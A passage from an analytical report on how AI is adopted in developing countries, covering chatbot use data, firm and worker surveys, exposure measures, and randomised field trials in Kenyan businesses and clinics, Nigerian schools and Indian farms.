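One possible reason is that chatbots work badly in many languages. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to estimate how much this matters. They call a language low-resource if it has very little digital text for training AI systems. In countries where such a language dominates, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3% in other countries.

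Most of that difference has other causes, because these countries also tend to be poorer. Adjusted for income per head, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, the estimated effect of language is 2.1 percentage points. The countries' average share was 10.0%, and it would have been about 12.1% without the language problem.

Misra and colleagues describe this as a shortfall of about 20%, dividing the 2.1-point gap by the actual share of 10.0%. Measured against the expected share of 12.1%, the shortfall is about 17%. The estimated gap is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points, and the interval just includes zero under two of the three alternative methods. The main method also weights some comparison countries much more heavily than others, so it has about as much information as a comparison with 21 equally weighted countries.

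Problems in the data could hide part of the effect of language. The researchers gave each country a single dominant language, with some odd results. Cameroon and Chad count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language, while Côte d'Ivoire counts as low-resource. Burkina Faso is low-resource and neighbouring Benin is high-resource, but Microsoft gives both the same regional estimate of 8.71%, so comparing them can't reveal any effect of language. But the analysis didn't adjust for education or literacy, which could make language look more important than it is.

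Conversations with chatbots are more direct evidence. Daepp and Slaughter studied people who regularly used Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. People in Asia and Africa wrote in English more often than one would expect from the number of English speakers there. Users rarely wrote in languages other than English if models scored below about 65% in them on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. Above that level, use tended to rise with the score. African languages, which averaged 41%, were almost absent.

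Language is probably one of the easier barriers to remove. The share of people in South Korea who use AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. Microsoft attributes the growth in use to these improvements, government policy and a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli films, so it is unclear how much came from the models' better Korean.

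South Korea is also rich and almost everyone there is online, so the same improvement in Hausa or Amharic would reach far fewer people. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the penalty between 2024 and 2025, although one year is a short time to look for a change.

### Schooling in poor countries, leisure in rich ones

People in richer and poorer countries also seem to use chatbots for different things. Daepp and Slaughter sampled up to 250 Copilot users in each country and up to 20 conversations per user, totaling 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations. They included only people with at least five conversations, to exclude those who had only tried the chatbot. An AI model sorted the conversations by purpose, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about as closely as the reviewers' labels matched each other.

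| Purpose | Rank correlation with income per head |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.64 |
| Paid work and job-seeking | −0.38 |
| Leisure | +0.69 |

In two-thirds of countries, most users used AI mainly for schooling, which includes anything that looks like a homework question. Schooling was especially common in poor countries, while leisure was more common in rich ones. Early research on the internet had found nearly the reverse, with disadvantaged people spending more of their time online on entertainment.

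Daepp and Slaughter give three possible explanations. Students may be among the first to adopt AI everywhere, and poor countries may be at an earlier stage of adoption, when students make up more of the users. People in rich countries may do their paid work with other chatbots, particularly subscription ones, and use Copilot for everything else. Or people in poor countries may really need more help with learning.

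The second explanation seems especially plausible for paid work, since office workers in rich countries are unlikely to have less use for AI. Daepp and Slaughter cite supporting research on other chatbots, which shows that people often use ChatGPT for writing and most commonly use Anthropic's Claude for programming. A single company's logs can therefore give a misleading picture of how people in a country use AI.

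However, the difference in using AI for learning may have lasted. According to Nam, in Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, users in the South still concentrated more on learning and skills, while those in the North more often used AI for shopping, searching for information and getting feedback.

If the students are learning, their countries could benefit, but probably not for years. A 15-year-old who gets good explanations of algebra from a chatbot will affect economic output only after finding a job that uses algebra. Students who get the chatbot to do their homework may not benefit at all, and the records don't show which students are doing this.

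### Use that the records miss

The figures for China are particularly uncertain because Microsoft has limited data from there, as it does from Russia and Iran. Its list of 19 services left out Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Misra and colleagues estimate that Chinese use more than doubled, from 8% to 20%, after DeepSeek launched a new model in January 2025, but the true level could easily be higher. China has so many people that an error there would noticeably change the average for the Global South.

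Traffic to ChatGPT is even less informative about such countries. OpenAI doesn't offer the service in China, and people who reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, appear to be somewhere else. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. People in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, so ChatGPT's traffic probably understates African use of AI as well.

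The biggest problem with using user counts to study economic change is that they ignore how much each person uses AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs several AI agents all day. User counts also treat someone planning a holiday the same as an accountant using AI for paid work. Traffic data give more weight to frequent users, but they can't separate work from leisure either. Both kinds of record largely miss AI that companies build into their own software, because people can use it without visiting a chatbot's website.

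The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) associated with AI agents on GitHub rose 28-fold between May 2025 and March 2026, from 83,000 to 2.3 million a month, according to Microsoft. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people who use AI rose by less than a fifth. Microsoft doesn't break the pull requests down by country, so a country whose share of users keeps pace could be falling far behind in this kind of use without it appearing in the data.

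## Surveys of firms and workers: AI in production

Unlike web traffic data, surveys of firms and workers can separate AI use at work from use for leisure or homework. In 2026, firms in six middle-income countries were a little over half as likely as American firms to use a chatbot, and less than half as likely to use AI to automate part of their work. Such figures depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question. Estimates of the share of American firms using AI around the end of 2025 range from 17% to 78%.

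### The World Bank's enterprise surveys

The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States for its 2026 report. The samples ranged from 358 firms in Jordan to 1,355 in India, with 392 in the United States. They included only formal manufacturing, construction and services firms with at least five workers. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) also lists surveys in Malaysia and Türkiye, which are not included in the figures below.

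| Share of firms using AI, 2026 | United States | Six developing countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, all firms | 34% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Chatbot, 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% | 1.4 |
| Chatbot, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Agents or automated processes, all firms | 24% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Agents or automated processes, 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% | 1.8 |
| Agents or automated processes, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% | 3.0 |

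The gap is wider for agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own, than for chatbots. Small firms use less AI than larger ones everywhere, but the gap between countries is much wider among larger firms. The World Bank also scored firms on how advanced their AI use was, with large American firms set at 100. The difference between the United States and the other countries was 13 points for small firms and 48 for larger ones.

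A lack of basic software doesn't explain this. Firms in the six countries were almost as likely as American ones to have a website, messaging apps and standard office programs, but only about three in ten of their workers used a computer every day. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that kept their records mainly by hand used some form of AI, mostly chatbots on phones. Such firms can use a chatbot to draft letters, but an AI agent can't do much with records kept on paper.

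The averages give each country equal weight, so Jordan counts as much as India. With about 360 firms per country, an estimate of 20% for a single country has a margin of error of at least four percentage points, so ranking the six countries is risky. None of the six is a low-income country, so the surveys provide no evidence about the places where AI use is probably lowest.

### The workers these surveys leave out

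In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. The surveys exclude farms, informal businesses and anyone working alone or in a very small firm, so the firms they cover employ only a small minority of workers. As a hypothetical example, if firms like those surveyed employ 15% of a country's workers, and a third of those workers are at firms that use a chatbot, then only 5% of the country's workers have an employer that uses one, and many of them may never use it themselves.

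A more selective sample gives a much higher figure. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, surveyed over 2,200 companies that it had backed directly or through funds in more than 85 countries. The World Bank's *How AI travels* says that roughly 40% of them reported some use of AI in June 2025. These companies had already attracted professional investors, so they are a poor guide to the average firm.

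### What holds firms back

To look for obstacles to AI use, the World Bank compared firms that use AI with firms that don't. Better-managed firms, exporters and firms that had recently introduced new products were more likely to use it. Among firms in the same country and industry, those with above-median management practices were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than those below the median. The World Bank estimated each relationship separately, and the groups overlap because a firm can be both well managed and an exporter, so the effects can't be added together.

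Productivity seems to matter much less. The World Bank writes that a 1% increase in labour productivity goes with a 1.2% increase in the likelihood of adoption, but its published coefficient implies a far weaker link, in which a firm twice as productive as another would be less than one percentage point more likely to use AI.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites research on 11 Danish occupations in which workers who didn't use AI most often mentioned a need for training. Restrictions by employers were another leading barrier. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-users in the United States were less likely than those in Europe to say that they had never heard of AI or that it was no use in their job.

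### How researchers measure exposure

Firms in poorer countries might use less AI because fewer of their jobs involve tasks AI can do. Economists use *exposure* to mean the share of tasks that AI could do or assist with, and they usually estimate it in three steps.

1. They take a list of the tasks in each occupation from a database such as O*NET, which covers the United States.
2. Experts or language models rate each task. One common test is whether a language model could do it as well as a person in less than half the time.
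3. They combine the ratings into a score for each occupation, then average the scores across a country's workforce.

The last step is

$$E_c = \sum_o s_{co}\, e_o$$

where $e_o$ is the score for occupation $o$ and $s_{co}$ is that occupation's share of employment in country $c$. Suppose clerks have a score of 60% and farmers 5%. A country where 30% of workers are clerks and the rest are farmers has an exposure of 21.5%. If only 10% are clerks, it is 10.5%.

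An occupation's AI exposure score is normally the same in every country, which is a serious weakness. A widely used global index by Pawel Gmyrek and colleagues draws on Polish data on the tasks in each occupation. A bookkeeper who works on paper in Malawi therefore gets the same score as one in Warsaw who uses accounting software. This probably makes poor countries look more exposed than they are. The task lists also go out of date as AI improves, and they leave out any new work that AI creates. Six common measures agree fairly well, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.91, but they share many methods and so could share mistakes.

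### Exposure explains only part of the lag

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. AI could make workers substantially more productive in another 16.2% and 18.7% of jobs, respectively, a much smaller difference. Together, the two categories cover about 21% of jobs in developing countries and 33% in rich ones.

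Actual use differs far more than this. The World Bank compared exposure with estimates of ChatGPT use among people who were already online.

| Income group | Share of internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while the exposure of jobs to AI was only about three times as high. If use rose in proportion to exposure, a twelvefold gap would remain. The true gap in use is probably smaller than 36-fold, because the estimates count internet addresses and people in rich countries tend to have more devices. But for exposure to explain the whole gap, the estimates would have to overstate it about twelvefold. Internet users in poor countries also tend to be better educated than other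 people there, so their jobs are probably more exposed than the national average, which leaves even more of the gap unexplained.

Within countries, a job's exposure to AI is a much better guide to whether workers use it. Henseke used a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, conducted face to face, mostly in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5% of workers used generative AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

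The link between exposure to AI and use of it was stronger for workers with degrees, for those whose jobs involved more problem-solving, and for employees who had a say in how their workplace was run. Across countries, it was stronger where more people used computers at work and more received training. These are among the complements to AI that poorer countries tend to lack, although the sample of 35 countries is too small to separate their effects with much confidence.

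### Differences within Europe

Workers' use of generative AI varies greatly even between countries with good electricity and internet access. Henseke found that 12% of workers across the 35 countries used it, but the share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. This relative gap is wider than the one between American firms and firms in the World Bank's six developing countries.

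Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six richer European countries in January and February 2026. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the European countries. Britain had the highest European share, at 36%, and Italy the lowest, at 26%. American workers also spent 5.2% of their working hours using it, more than three times the share in Germany, France or Italy.

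In the United States, 26% of workers already used generative AI in late 2024, so Italy is a little over a year behind in usage. The gap seems to be growing, since the American share rose by 3.6 percentage points between mid-2025 and early 2026, while the shares in Germany, France and Italy each rose by about one point or less.

Among firms with at least ten employees in the European Union, the share using AI for any purpose rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. In 2025 it was above 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden but below 10% in Greece, Bulgaria, Poland and Romania. The standard deviation across countries doubled, from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points. The average grew faster, so the spread narrowed slightly relative to the average.

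### Management and the gap between Europe and the United States

A ChatGPT subscription costs about the same in Europe as in the United States, so price can't explain the difference. Bick and colleagues tried to explain it with a standard technique called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition:

$$A_c - A_{US} = (X_c - X_{US})\,\beta_{US} + X_c\,(\beta_c - \beta_{US})$$

Here $A$ is the share of workers using AI, $X$ describes the mix of workers and firms, and $\beta$ is how strongly each characteristic is associated with using AI. The first term is the gap that would exist if workers of each type were as likely to use AI as they are in the United States. The second is the part of the gap that the mix doesn't explain.

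The average gap was 10.9 percentage points in the combined 2025 and 2026 data. Differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 55% of it. They accounted for the whole gap for Sweden and none of it for Britain.

Bick and colleagues then added to their analysis whether employers encouraged staff to use AI. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap, and all the factors together accounted for nearly all of it. The 80% and the earlier 55% overlap because workers in large firms and office jobs are also more likely to be encouraged.

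Management practices matter for AI use mainly through this encouragement. Workers were more likely to use AI if their employers rewarded good performance, promoted people on merit and dealt with poor performers. But these practices no longer predicted AI use once Bick and colleagues accounted for encouragement, training and access to AI tools.

Among workers whose employers provided neither training nor tools, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if their employer did not. This gap probably overstates the effect of encouragement, because employers have more reason to promote AI where it is already useful or popular. Getting reluctant firms to encourage their staff might raise use by much less. Henseke puts more weight on workers' own skills and the content of their jobs. The two explanations are compatible, since a worker may need both a suitable job and a willing employer.

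### Few firms report large effects

Most firms that use AI have yet to see it affect their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, however small, was unchanged at 37%.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% of the firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. According to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper, 69% of the firms used AI. If the 80% includes firms without AI, and none of those reported an effect, then at most about 29% of the firms using AI reported one. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next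 three years.

Workers who used AI told Bick and colleagues that it saved them an average of 5.8% of their working time. The average saving across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, was 2.3% in the United States and 1.4% in the six European countries. These figures are based on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, and employers gain only if workers do something useful with the time saved.

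Bick and colleagues found that productivity had grown faster since 2022 in European industries where more firms used AI in 2025. They found no such pattern for 2015–2019, which makes it less likely that these industries had always grown faster. But they don't claim that AI caused the difference, and industries that were doing well after the pandemic may have had more money to spend on AI.

### How the question changes the answer

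American firms show how much survey design matters.

| Survey | Date | Who and what it covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Early 2025 | Employers of all sizes; AI used to produce goods or services | 7% |
| US Census Bureau | November 2025 | Employers of all sizes; AI used in any business function | 17% |
| World Bank | 2026 | Formal firms with at least five workers; chatbots | 34% |
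| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms with a senior executive willing to respond; a list of AI technologies | 78% |

The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the rise from 7% to 17% doesn't measure growth in AI use. A firm that used AI only for marketing could reasonably have answered no to the old question. In the European Union, five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it for production. Bick and colleagues estimate from the European pattern that 34% of American firms would have counted as users in early 2025 if the Census Bureau had asked about a list of technologies. This figure matches the World Bank's by coincidence. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the Census figure had reached a quarter of businesses by December 2026.

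The 78% figure is high partly because it gives more weight to firms with more employees. Without this weighting, it falls to 69%. Large firms also seem to be over-represented. The researchers asked executives about their personal use of AI first, which may have led some to count that as use by the firm.

Surveys of workers are also hard to compare because they use different questions. Henseke's 12% comes from a question about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". A telephone survey from 2024 and 2025 found that 30% of workers in the European Union had used "AI-powered tools" at least once in the past year. The safest comparisons, such as those by the World Bank and by Bick and colleagues, use the same question in every country.

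Managers may not know that their staff use AI. About 44% of American employees receive no encouragement, training or tools for AI from their employers, compared with 70% in Italy. Across the seven countries, a tenth of employees without this support use AI anyway. If that share holds in both the United States and Italy, they make up about a tenth of American AI users and a quarter of Italian ones. Surveys of firms may therefore miss more AI use where employers do little to support it, which could include many poorer countries.

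People also overlook AI that other companies have built into their products. Bick and colleagues treat their own estimates as a lower bound, warning that workers may not count the AI summaries in Google's search results. In Kenya, Safaricom uses AI to decide which M-Pesa customers can borrow. A shopkeeper whose loan depends on that decision could truthfully answer in a survey that the shop doesn't use AI.

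## Field trials in poorer countries: from access to results

Researchers have run randomised trials in several poorer countries to test whether giving firms, clinics and schools a good AI tool improves their results, as it should if access to AI is the main thing they lack. The tools often changed what people did within weeks or months. The evidence that they improved health or raised incomes is much weaker, partly because few trials were large or long enough to detect such effects.

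### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an AI business adviser to a random half of 640 small business owners in Kenya. The adviser answered questions over WhatsApp and ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The researchers gave it instructions about Kenyan conditions so that it would suggest, for example, an informal savings group rather than venture capital. The other owners got a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned when they described changes to their business.

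On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much the businesses vary), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Owners who had been doing better than the median improved by about 15% compared with similar owners without the adviser, while those below the median did about 8% worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a less certain gain. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the two groups, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

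In most earlier experiments, such as those on customer support, AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. In those jobs, the AI's text made up much of the finished work. The Kenyan owners had to choose from about two dozen suggestions. Strong and weak owners asked similar questions, got similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it. But weaker owners more often chose generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, which lose money if they don't bring in enough customers. Stronger owners found more specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the difference between the two groups.

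The owners reported their own revenue and profit, and only for about two months after they got the adviser. They were also an unusual group, because the researchers recruited them through Facebook. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Even so, 80% had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The trial ended in 2023, so it did not test newer models.

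### Free consulting for Indian textile firms

An older experiment, without AI, helps explain why good advice may not be enough. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) provided free consulting to 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month assessing each plant. In the treatment plants, they then spent four more months helping managers adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on a schedule.

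Productivity rose by 17% in the first year in the plants that got the full treatment. These plants went from using about a quarter of the practices to a little under two-thirds, leaving more than a third unused despite months of free help. Plants that got only the assessment increased their use by about 12 percentage points, compared with 38 for plants that got the full treatment. A chatbot is probably closer to the assessment, because it can describe a better way to manage stock but can't stay on the factory floor until people start using that method.

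Some owners had never heard of the practices, while others didn't believe they would be profitable or were too busy to introduce them. When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still well ahead of the comparison plants. With only 17 firms, the estimates are imprecise, and all the firms had agreed to let consultants in.

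AI could make the first of these problems much smaller, since an owner can now ask about stock control for almost nothing. It is less clear whether AI helps an owner who doubts the answer or has no time to act on it. The link between good management and AI use in the World Bank's firm surveys is consistent with this explanation, but the surveys can't establish causation.

### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

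Health care has the largest trials. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check for mistakes. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As a clinical officer fills in a patient's electronic record, the tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer has to open a red one before continuing. Penda ran the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o because answers had to come early enough in the visit to be useful.

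Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 55% to 48%. The share of patients who later reported feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Because the physicians judged care from the notes, a tool that improved only the notes could appear to have improved care.

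A randomised trial followed in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted comparison |
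|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | Odds 23% lower with AI (95% interval: 45% lower to 8% higher) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.3% | No significant difference |
| Appropriate treatment plan | – | – | Odds 71% higher with AI |

Treatment failure was more common in the AI group in the raw figures but less common after adjustment, presumably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics and clinicians. One clinic had 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group to one more.

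Clinicians made better plans, but the trial couldn't show that patients recovered more often. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could require a trial of more than 100,000 patients. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so a worse clinic might gain more if it could use the tool.

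Clinicians often failed to act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

The AI model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient. But the 4 cents doesn't include the cost of the digital systems Penda had already built. It introduced electronic records in 2017 and automatic reminders based on fixed rules in 2019–20. The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, worked only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background. Korom and colleagues found that its effects grew once managers started actively encouraging staff to use it.

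Results from elsewhere are less encouraging. The World Bank describes research in Nigeria in which a language model did not reliably spot missed diagnoses. Health workers liked its feedback but were not good at telling good advice from bad. In Rwanda, researchers wanted a model to make referral decisions from recordings of consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

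### Tutoring in Nigeria and Ghana

Tutoring has produced some of the clearest gains. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested an after-school English programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, where teachers guided them in using Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. About half of the eligible students wanted to take part, and the researchers randomly chose participants from this group.

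Scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was 0.23. Scores in the school's ordinary third-term exam also rose, by 0.21, according to the World Bank. The exam result is more convincing because the researchers hadn't designed the exam around the programme.

The trial doesn't show how much of this came from AI. Participants were offered 18 hours of extra supervised lessons in a computer lab, while the comparison group had no equivalent. A teacher with ordinary software might have achieved some of the same gain. All the students had also volunteered, so they may have been keener than their classmates.

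In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor raised scores by 0.36 standard deviations. This result and the Nigerian one are both well above the average of 0.12 across six studies in five countries. The World Bank treats that average as equal to about half a year of schooling. By the same conversion, the Nigerian students gained almost a year and a half of schooling in six weeks. That probably reflects how little students learn in an ordinary school year as much as how good the tutor was. The World Bank also warns that small pilot studies may overstate the average effect.

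Supervision seems to matter a great deal. In Türkiye, students who practised with an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT did worse once it was taken away than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards against handing over answers reduced the harm. Many students in poorer countries already use chatbots for schoolwork, presumably with no teacher watching, so their experience may be closer to that of the students in Türkiye than those in Benin City.

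### Farm advice

The largest gains reported for farm advice come from the weakest comparisons. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't. The World Bank points out that the farmers who sign up may be better managers or have more fertiliser.

A randomised trial of 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha found more modest effects (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*). A phone advice service, Ama Krushi, improved farmers' knowledge and got more of them to adopt recommended practices. The World Bank reports that it also increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost at scale.

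Those ratios are high mainly because the service is cheap. If it costs 15 cents per farmer a year, the lowest figure the World Bank gives, the benefit is only about $1.35 to $2.25 per farmer. The service is an excellent use of public money, but a benefit that small won't change many farmers' lives. The service started in 2018 and added AI later, so AI may account for little of the benefit.

Better evidence on chatbots is coming. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* registers a trial in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure how a chatbot called Farmer.Chat affects yields and household income. A trial of the same chatbot in Ethiopia began in June 2026 and will run until the end of 2027, according to *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. By then, the available AI models will probably be very different. For now, much of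 the evidence comes from users. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), on pilot services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, includes a survey of over 800 farmers, but a survey of users can't measure what their harvests would have been without the services.

Weather forecasts have spread much faster. In May and June 2025, India's government sent AI forecasts of when the monsoon would begin to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. The forecasts came by text message, so farmers didn't need a smartphone or an internet connection. A small team could run the system centrally, using the government's existing lists of farmers.

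That rollout can't show how much a forecast is worth, because it randomised only whether farmers got voice calls in addition to texts. An earlier trial in Indian villages compared farmers with and without a monsoon forecast. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* reports that farmers changed their production and investment in response to the forecast.

### Accuracy in new places

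Tools can also fail because they are less accurate in a new country. Kamulegeya and colleagues, in *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (2019), tested Skin Image Search, an app that identifies skin diseases from photographs. It was right for 21 of 123 Ugandan images, or 17%, compared with a reported 70% on light skin. Newer image models may do much better, but a developer's accuracy figure from another population doesn't show that they do.

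Software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays transfers better to poorer countries, though its accuracy varies by product and patient. The World Health Organization has recommended it for screening since 2021. Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey in South Africa*, tested 12 commercial products. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best two scored about 0.9 and three scored below 0.8. The products generally did worst with older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before. South Africa has many patients in the last two groups.

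The score at which a clinic should send someone for further tests also differed between products, and even between versions of the same product. A clinic that installs an update without checking this score could start missing patients or sending far too many for tests, even if the new version is better overall.

Training a system on local data doesn't always solve the problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used mobile phone records and satellite images to decide who should get emergency cash. This missed fewer poor people than choosing by area alone. In Bangladesh, researchers trained a similar system on local phone records to find the poorest 21% of households. The World Bank reports that it found only 32% of them, while a simple method based on a survey of household possessions found 52%. Choosing at random would have found 21%. Phone use wasn't closely related to poverty there.

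### Which results came quickly

AI made a difference quickly when it did one job that too few people were available to do. In Rwanda, software that checked eye photographs for damage from diabetes gave patients a result immediately instead of making them wait for a human grader. The World Bank reports that this increased the share who followed up on a referral by 30%. Patients didn't need to choose between suggestions or reorganise anything.

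| Trial | AI system | What changed first | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan businesses | GPT-4, tested in 2023 | Which changes owners made | Profit and revenue: no detectable average effect |
| Kenyan clinics | GPT-4o, tested in 2025 | Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans | Treatment failure: no significant effect |
| Nigerian schools | GPT-4 | Test scores | Later education and earnings: too early to measure |
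| Rwandan eye screening | Image-reading software | Attendance after referral | Loss of sight: no result reported |

The other gains needed more than access. The tutored students had teachers and computer labs, and the clinics had electronic records and managers who pushed staff to use the tool. The Kenyan business owners had only their own judgement, which was not enough for the weaker half. Like the Kenyan households that got a free electricity connection, these weaker owners could use the technology immediately but had trouble earning more from it.

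Few researchers measure final outcomes. A review cited by the World Bank screened more than 280,000 papers in March 2026 and found nearly 10,000 on health interventions that used AI. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting. Of those, 17 measured the tool's causal effect, and some of these studied the cost or quality of care rather than patients' health.

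The main trials of language models also tested systems that are now well out of date. Publication can take most of a year. The clinic trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and its results came out on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Newer models should give better advice, which would help most where the advice was poor, as in the Nigerian clinics. At Penda, though, the bigger problem was getting clinicians to act on advice that was already sound. AI agents that themselves order stock or book follow-up visits might avoid some of that problem, but the business and clinic trials tested only tools that gave advice.

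## From a capability milestone to a deployment date

Field trials study tools that people already have. A forecaster usually has to start earlier, with the news that an AI system can now do some task, and estimate when that will matter in a particular country. This means estimating how long it will take for a product to work there, how long for enough firms to use it, and how long for output to respond.

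The date of a capability milestone depends on the standard used. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the research group gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of capability. A milestone based on benchmark scores can therefore come well before an employer would agree that the AI can do the job.

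The order in which countries adopt AI is easier to predict than the dates. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that a country's exposure to AI accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in the use of Anthropic's Claude and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's adoption figures. But exposure can be predicted from national income and the share of white-collar jobs, so this mostly confirms that rich, office-based economies use more AI. It is less clear how high use will go. Misra and colleagues saw it levelling off at 25 to 40% of working-age people in richer countries and suggested this might be a ceiling, but South Korea has since passed 40%.

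The dates have to come from precedents, and researchers disagree about whether the old ones apply.

### The case that past lags apply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes few of these limits. Their example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. They expect much the same of AI that improves itself, because most of the obstacles are outside the AI system.

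In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan contrasts the 40% of American adults who use generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours that involve it. That share has since grown quickly, but by early 2026 American workers were still using AI for only 5.2% of their working time.

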